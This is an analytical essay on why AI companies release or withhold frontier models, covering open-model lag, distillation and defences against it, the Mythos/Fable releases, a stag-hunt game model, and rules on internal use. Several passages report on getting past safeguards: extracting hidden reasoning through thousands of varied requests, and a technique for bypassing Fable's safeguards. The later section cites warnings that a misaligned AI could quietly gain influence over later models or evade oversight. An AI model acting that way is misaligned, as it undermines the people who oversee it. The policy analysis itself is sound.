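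Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December.

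Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some open models may therefore have learned to do well on familiar tests without gaining the general ability those tests are meant to measure. Copying a narrow set of answers could have this effect, but so could ordinary training aimed at well-known tests.

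The lag also seems longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in that field. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). American companies protect cyber skills more carefully than most other skills. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and then turned to another American company's best model. If guarding the outputs explains the whole difference between the cyber lag and the general lag Epoch AI found, it added two or three months.

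All these figures count from the day a closed model became available. A leading company may have used the model internally for months before then, which would make its real lead longer. Some of the lag is also hard to remove by copying. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months, even for a rival that knows exactly what to do.

This delay would make unauthorised distillation much less dangerous in a fast takeoff. In AI 2027, Agent-3-mini goes on sale in July 2027. A rival that trained on its answers for three months would finish in October, when OpenBrain is already using Agent-4. With a research multiplier of 4 or more, OpenBrain would have made at least as much progress in those three months as it would have made in a year at the old pace.

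### Using the agent for research

A rival that buys an agent can use it for research right away, without waiting for a training run. Anthropic reported that several of the companies it accused were doing this. Alibaba used Claude to develop internal systems for building models and to study new model designs. SenseTime used it to write distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Z.ai used it to filter training data and write practice tasks. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development and tried to trick the agent into believing it was a MiniMax product.

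This may explain why Alibaba's total is so large. Lambert says developers use about a million problems to start a model reasoning, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 150 times that number. Alibaba probably discarded many of the answers, but some of the traffic must have been this everyday research work.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much faster these companies worked as a result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute more efficiently than the human experts in TasteVal, and it is on sale, so rivals with an account can use it too. In April, Epoch AI said leading companies' research gains from their own AI were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

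The lead a seller loses in this way depends on what rivals could use otherwise:

Extra progress by the rival = (multiplier with the purchased model − multiplier without it) × time

In AI 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027, and Agent-2 triples it. Suppose rivals already have something like Agent-1, and OpenBrain sells them Agent-2 for six months. In that time, they make as much progress as they would have made in 18 months at the old pace, instead of 12. OpenBrain, working at three times the old pace, needs two months to make the extra six months of progress, so the sale shortens its lead by about two months.

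That is probably too high for rivals with few chips, because the agents they buy would soon run out of experiments to work on. It may be too low for a rival that has plenty of chips for experiments but too few for running agents, because buying an agent's work also gives it the use of the seller's chips. Lambert makes the same point about Chinese developers, who can get access to a forbidden model more easily than they can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

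Price limits how much agent labour a rival can buy. OpenBrain uses about 430,000 H100e to run its own AI researchers in early 2027. At $78,000 of revenue per H100e per year, a rival that wanted the same amount of agent labour would pay about $33 billion a year. A large American competitor might be able to afford that, and OpenBrain could use the money to buy chips. A small competitor would have to choose a few tasks carefully.

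This kind of use is also harder to spot than distillation. A distiller sends thousands of similar prompts, but an engineer who asks an agent to fix a training program looks much like any other programmer. To keep its agent out of rivals' research, a company would have to refuse a lot of ordinary machine-learning work.

### Learning that something is possible

Rivals can also learn from a release without using the model. Once they know a method works, they can put people and chips into reproducing it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did.

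A small team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first of its kind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, one of these later models, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many.

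AlphaFold 2 is the clearer example, because DeepSeek may have relied on distillation as well as the idea behind o1 when it built R1. OpenAI has accused it of obtaining o1's hidden reasoning. Neither case shows how long the followers would have taken if the leader had kept its work secret. They might have been years away, or already working on the same thing.

Epoch AI thinks copying ideas does little to help companies with less compute overtake those with more. Leading companies also read their rivals' published research, and researchers move in both directions. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't take all their methods from others.

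If a company announced that an unreleased model had automated coding and published its test scores, rivals would learn much of what they could learn from a release. OpenBrain avoids this with Agent-2 by telling almost nobody what the model can do.

### What a distilled release gives away

Selling only a distilled model limits how much rivals can learn. Rivals who train on its answers are distilling an already distilled model, and they can't collect the larger model's solutions to the hardest problems. The agent they can buy for their own research is also less capable.

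How much a developer protects its larger model by selling only a smaller one depends on how different the two are. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, so for everyday requests a rival would have learned almost as much from the small model. Lambert says the best model to distill from is often a smaller, less obvious one. A developer can therefore help rivals a lot by selling a mini model, particularly if it was built to keep the larger model's reasoning skill.

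Selling a distilled model also makes copying cheaper for rivals. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. At OpenAI's list prices, that many output tokens would cost $5 million from GPT-6 Astra, $500,000 from GPT-6.1 Terra and $50,000 from GPT-6 Luna.

For a company like MiniMax, even the highest of these prices is small next to what it spends on research compute. Lower prices matter more to small developers. They also make new uses affordable, such as having the purchased model grade every attempt a student model makes during reinforcement learning. Lambert says developers can't afford to use Fable this way. They could afford a model that costs a hundredth as much, though its grades would be less reliable.

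Selling a distilled model instead of the full one probably gives away less to rivals that can already pay for the best models on sale, and more to everyone else. In a takeoff, the best-funded rivals are the most likely to threaten the leader, so OpenBrain gains some protection by selling Agent-3-mini instead of Agent-3. But rivals can still use Agent-3-mini for their research immediately.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

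Companies have several ways to make distillation harder, and most of them also make the product worse for some honest customers.

Hiding a model's reasoning denies rivals the most useful text for training their own models. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably for the same reason, according to Interconnects. But customers lose a way to see where an answer went wrong, and academics lose research material. Rivals can also sometimes extract the hidden reasoning. Anthropic reported that one developer tried to extract Claude's with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

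Account checks are meant to keep distillers out altogether. Anthropic can require people to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on universities, security researchers and startups, because false accounts often came through programmes for these groups. Honest applicants now wait longer, and resellers can still get around the checks by replacing a banned account with a new one or using access keys stolen from real customers.

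Usage limits work best against a distiller with few accounts. Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. An honest customer's coding agent could plausibly make that many, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba would have stopped some of Anthropic's best customers too. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend looking for suspicious patterns instead, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

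American AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but these terms mainly restrain companies that intend to obey them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American developer, legally trained its Inkling model partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American competitor despite the ban. Sequoia objects that honest Western developers have no direct and lawful way to learn from the best American models.

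A company can also change its model's answers so that a model trained on them learns less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the reasoning so that it harms the second model's training while the original model's answers stay accurate. The same method can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps the owner show later that someone trained on its outputs. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage and proposes testing each defence against attackers with different numbers of queries and prompts. A defence that works against 10,000 queries may fail against 100 million.

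The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. If a company suspects the wrong person, an honest customer may get worse answers without knowing why. Distillers are more likely to notice because, according to the agencies, they already check the quality of the answers they collect.

None of this does much about transcripts that other people have already saved. SenseTime didn't need an account to buy conversations, and Martindale considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic can still act against the resellers who record the conversations.

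### The theft of a model that was never on sale

As far as Anthropic can tell, withholding a model prevents most of this copying. By September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the general public. But rivals can still hire its researchers, listen to gossip or steal the models.

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 even though OpenBrain never releases it. The spies use an employee's access to copy the model's weights in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. DeepCent then has the complete model, without the losses of distillation. It can retrain Agent-2 and run as many copies as its chips allow, and OpenBrain can't cut off its access.

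Stealing Agent-2 would be worth much more than the copying Anthropic has described. AI Futures Project expects stealing Agent-1 could have sped up China's research by nearly 50%, and Agent-2 is a much better researcher. China's leaders had considered taking Agent-1 but worried they might succeed only once. OpenBrain kept Agent-2 off the market, which denied it to paying rivals for months but to DeepCent for only a few weeks.

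In the scenario, DeepCent still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own chips, and it has far fewer chips than OpenBrain. Russia gains even less from spying because it has no large AI project in which to use the algorithmic secrets it regularly steals from American companies.

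## Why companies withhold their best models, and why they release them

A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, takes too many chips to serve, could be copied by rivals, or is worth more to the company's own researchers than to customers. Outsiders find these motives hard to tell apart because each leads to the same decision. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to about 50 organisations in April 2026. Nine weeks later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale.

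### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft blog post in which Anthropic called the model by far the most powerful it had developed. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and said it was being deliberate about the release because the model was so capable.

On April 7 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that defend important software early access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could also use the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for them, and the terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

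Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its hacking skill. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. The card adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic planned to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Willison quotes this plan and finds the security risks credible.

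Ben Thompson also thinks the danger may be real, but in Stratechery he points to two commercial advantages of limited access. Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had got worse. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so their heavy use of Mythos would have taken up chips without bringing in more money, whereas a few large companies paying by the token would bring in more money the more they used it.

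The second advantage is protection from copying. Chinese developers who can't use Mythos can't train on its answers, so their open models stay further behind and Anthropic can keep its prices high. Thompson adds that other firms have more reason to buy chips when there are good open models to run on them. If open models are worse, those firms want fewer chips, and Anthropic can get more chips on better terms.

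Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released Mythos 5, the version without some of those safeguards, only to approved partners. Anthropic kept this division in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and again in November.

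| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 organisations, for cybersecurity | $125 |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | General public | $50 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | General public | $50 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | General public | $40 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Approved security and biomedical organisations | $40 |

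Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When a Fable user asks about a risky topic, a weaker model often answers instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). So by November, Anthropic was selling its best publicly known model to everyone and withholding only some of its abilities.

### Evidence for each motive

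The November arrangement is good evidence that security matters to Anthropic. The two versions cost the same and presumably need about the same compute, so a chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic restricts only one of them. Fear of copying can't explain much of the restriction either, since a rival can train on Fable's answers about almost everything except hacking and biology.

The April decision is harder to interpret. In the leaked draft, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it much more efficient before a general release, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Fable 5 then cost customers 60% less per token than Mythos Preview. Even so, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed, according to i-SCOOP, a business technology site.

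The June release also came while SpaceX was handing over chips that Anthropic had rented mainly to serve subscribers. Anthropic got new safeguards and new chips at about the same time, so the release date doesn't show which it had been waiting for.

The White House opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, partly because officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This reply doesn't contradict Thompson, because a company with enough chips to serve 120 organisations can still have far too few to serve millions of subscribers.

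Fear of copying looks like a weaker motive for withholding models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude, yet it released Fable 5 to the public in June. It may still have valued a few months in which nobody could train on the outputs of a Mythos-class model.

Anthropic also had a research motive for withholding Mythos Preview. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that the model quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Employees could have kept using the model after a general release, so the estimated gain is a reason to withhold it only if customers would have used chips that employees needed.

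The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers suspect Anthropic of stressing the danger to advertise its models, though the article describes the two-version release as reasonable. Anthropic also had a financial reason to end the restriction. It put Fable 5 on sale just over a week after confidentially filing for its share sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

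Anthropic's internal forecasts from April would help most to separate these motives. If they showed enough chips for a general release at a profitable price, a compute shortage was not the reason. Dated test results for the safeguards would show whether Fable 5 went on sale as soon as the safeguards worked. Records of chip use would test the research motive. If research was the reason, the chips that Mythos customers didn't get would have been running experiments and internal agents, not older models for other customers.

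Without such records, the best evidence would come from a case where only one condition changes. For example, a company might keep withholding a model despite having plenty of spare chips, or lift its restrictions after a large delivery of chips without improving its safeguards.

### The argument for keeping models in-house

In July 2026 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that AI companies might stop selling access to their best models and sell only products built with them. He reasons that a company with a long lead can sell its model at a high markup, but if several companies are tied, they earn little from the models themselves and have to compete on products. Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead, and that their best move may be to build products with their newest models while competitors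 have to use older ones.

This kind of withholding would free few chips for research. A company that keeps its model from competing software firms but sells its own coding tool still has to run the model for everyone who uses the tool.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026) proposes that AI companies use their models to make money directly, which could free many more chips. The main example is trading. If only one firm has a model that can predict how share prices will react to company results, it can trade before the price moves. If a second firm gets the same model, both try to make the same trades, and together they earn less than the first firm would have earned alone. A model could therefore be worth more to a single owner than to all its potential customers together.

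Anthropic would have to be very successful at trading to replace the revenue from its customers. Abramovitch estimates the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, and Anthropic would need about a third of that to match its annualised sales of $68 billion.

A smaller trading business could still help a company that is short of chips. At OpenBrain's $78,000 per H100e, 100,000 H100e serving customers earn $7.8 billion a year. If a company could earn the same amount by trading, about 4% of the industry's revenue, with only 10,000 H100e, it could move the other 90,000 to research without losing income. Nobody has shown that an AI company can do this. Abramovitch mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence trades with its own models, and notes that Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs. But Anthropic could also have bought the company to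 improve what it sells to drug makers.

The most immediate objection to keeping models in-house is lost revenue. Kantrowitz expects that withholding them would wipe out income from metered access, which was a serious concern for companies preparing to sell shares. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. It could keep selling them older models, but customers who need the best would have a reason to leave. Since its November listing, it has had public shareholders who expect those sales to grow.

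Kantrowitz thinks there may be five, six or seven companies at the frontier, which also weakens his proposal. If one of them starts selling a comparable model after four months, the company that withheld its model will have had only that long to build a better product and win customers with it.

Sam Altman has publicly rejected withholding the best models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Kantrowitz quotes, and he called concentration of power with AI terrifying. In September he again named this concentration as one of the two biggest risks (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). Altman's promise of wide access is easy for OpenAI to keep while selling models is profitable. He also set no deadline, so OpenAI could keep the promise and still reserve each new model for its own researchers for six months.

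### A two-company release game

Suppose two companies, A and B, finish equally good models at the same time. Each can release its model, or keep it for research and go on selling an older one. The numbers below are invented and combine the effects on research, revenue and copying. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
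| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If companies A and B both withhold their best models, they keep their customers and have more chips for research. If only A releases its best model, it wins customers from B but has to use chips to serve them. If both release, they share the customers, cut prices and learn from each other's models.

A does better by withholding if B withholds (4 instead of 3) and by releasing if B releases (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B. Both companies do best if both withhold, but once both have released, neither gains by withdrawing its model alone. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

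A's choice depends on p, the probability it gives to B withholding. Withholding gives A an average of 4p, and releasing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p). Withholding is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

More competitors make withholding harder to sustain. If A has five rivals that decide independently, and a release by any one does as much damage as a release by B, withholding makes sense for A only if it believes each rival is at least 92% likely to withhold. An agreement between the companies might provide that confidence, but it could break competition law, and each company would struggle to check what the others have in-house.

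A can reduce the risk by preparing its model for sale and releasing it as soon as B releases its own. If this raises A's result from 0 to 1.5 when B releases first, A should withhold whenever it thinks the chance that B will withhold is more than one in three.

OpenBrain follows this strategy in AI 2027 when it responds to its competitors' July releases with Agent-3-mini. But unlike A, OpenBrain has a lead. For several months its competitors' best models are no better than what it already sells, so it can withhold its newest model even if they release everything. The game describes OpenBrain's position only once its competitors catch up with its products.

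OpenBrain can also sell a distilled model, Agent-3-mini, which attracts customers without using many chips. Suppose selling a distilled model gives A a payoff of 3.5 if B withholds and 2.5 if B releases, which beats releasing the full model in both cases. Withholding everything also becomes less attractive, since A would now have to be more than 83% sure that B will withhold, assuming A can't respond quickly. If these numbers are roughly right, distillation makes companies more likely to sell something and less likely to sell their best model.

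### How long companies wait before release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before outside partners got access. Fifteen weeks after staff began using it, the public could buy Fable 5, a later model with similar abilities. Before giving staff the early version, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's internal systems. It had never run such a check before using a model internally.

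Companies rarely publish when their staff start using a model, so figures for other developers are less exact. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, but it spent much of those seven months on testing and safety work. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Google gave its gold-medal model to a small group of mathematicians and offered subscribers a faster, weaker version within two weeks.

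Abramovitch believes companies now keep models in-house longer than safety testing requires, but gives no dates. Most of the known delays are a few months long, and none is like OpenBrain's decision never to sell Agent-2.

But if research is twice as fast as it was, a 15-week wait leaves the public as far behind as a 30-week wait would have before.

### What the public gains and loses

Withholding models hides how quickly AI is improving. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the speedup to a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation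 much harder to defend. Including recent ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

To avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public therefore has to rely on METR's conclusions and cannot check them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

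Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company about its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had shared neither the models nor its data, nobody outside the company could have raised this possibility.

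The other main worry about secrecy is that it could concentrate power. If only one company had the best model, it could use it to trade, find software flaws or design products, and competitors might not understand why they were losing. It would also have far more compute for running the model than any customer. Project Glasswing spread the benefits of Mythos Preview a little, but mostly to large organisations. A small hospital outside the programme had to wait for its software suppliers to fix the flaws that the model found.

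General release, on the other hand, gives dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws by April, and organisations need time to repair them on every affected computer. Early access for defenders helps only if they finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model. Open models catch up within months in hacking too, so the defenders did not have long.

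Safeguards reduce the danger of release, but people keep finding ways around them. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic believed the reason was a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. But it adds that Anthropic suspects no company can yet make a model's safeguards perfect.

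Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it had no reliable way to identify foreign users in real time (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Two weeks later, the government let trusted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). By July 1, it had lifted the controls on both models without explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

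A company can reduce secrecy without selling a dangerous model. It can publish test results and let outside evaluators examine the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, whose system card ran to more than 200 pages. Rivals then learn what is possible, but they can't use the model or train on its answers. These steps do much less to reduce concentration of power, because the company still decides who may use the model.

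### Rules on internal use

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that almost nothing governed how companies used advanced models internally. It described two main dangers. An AI with the wrong goals could use its role in automated research to gain influence over later models while few people knew the AI existed. A company whose AIs quickly improved one another through research could also gain enough power to threaten democratic government before anyone outside noticed.

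Apollo recommended that companies test models before using them internally, limit who may use them and for what, and set up a body to oversee internal use. It also called for companies to share selected information with governments and plan jointly for emergencies. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos was a small, voluntary step in this direction.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from these models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, and the law doesn't limit how long a company may use a model internally without releasing it.

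These duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that had never sold anything could therefore train a very capable model and use it for research without having to comply. A company that stopped selling when a takeoff began would still have to comply for the rest of that year and through the next because of its earlier revenue.

The European Union's AI Act depends more on sales, because its main duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market. The act's preamble says this does not include a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Using an AI to design a company's next commercial model might count as essential, but the act doesn't say so.

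The American order of June 2026 also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not bar American employees, so they could in principle have kept using both models for research while no customer had access to either.
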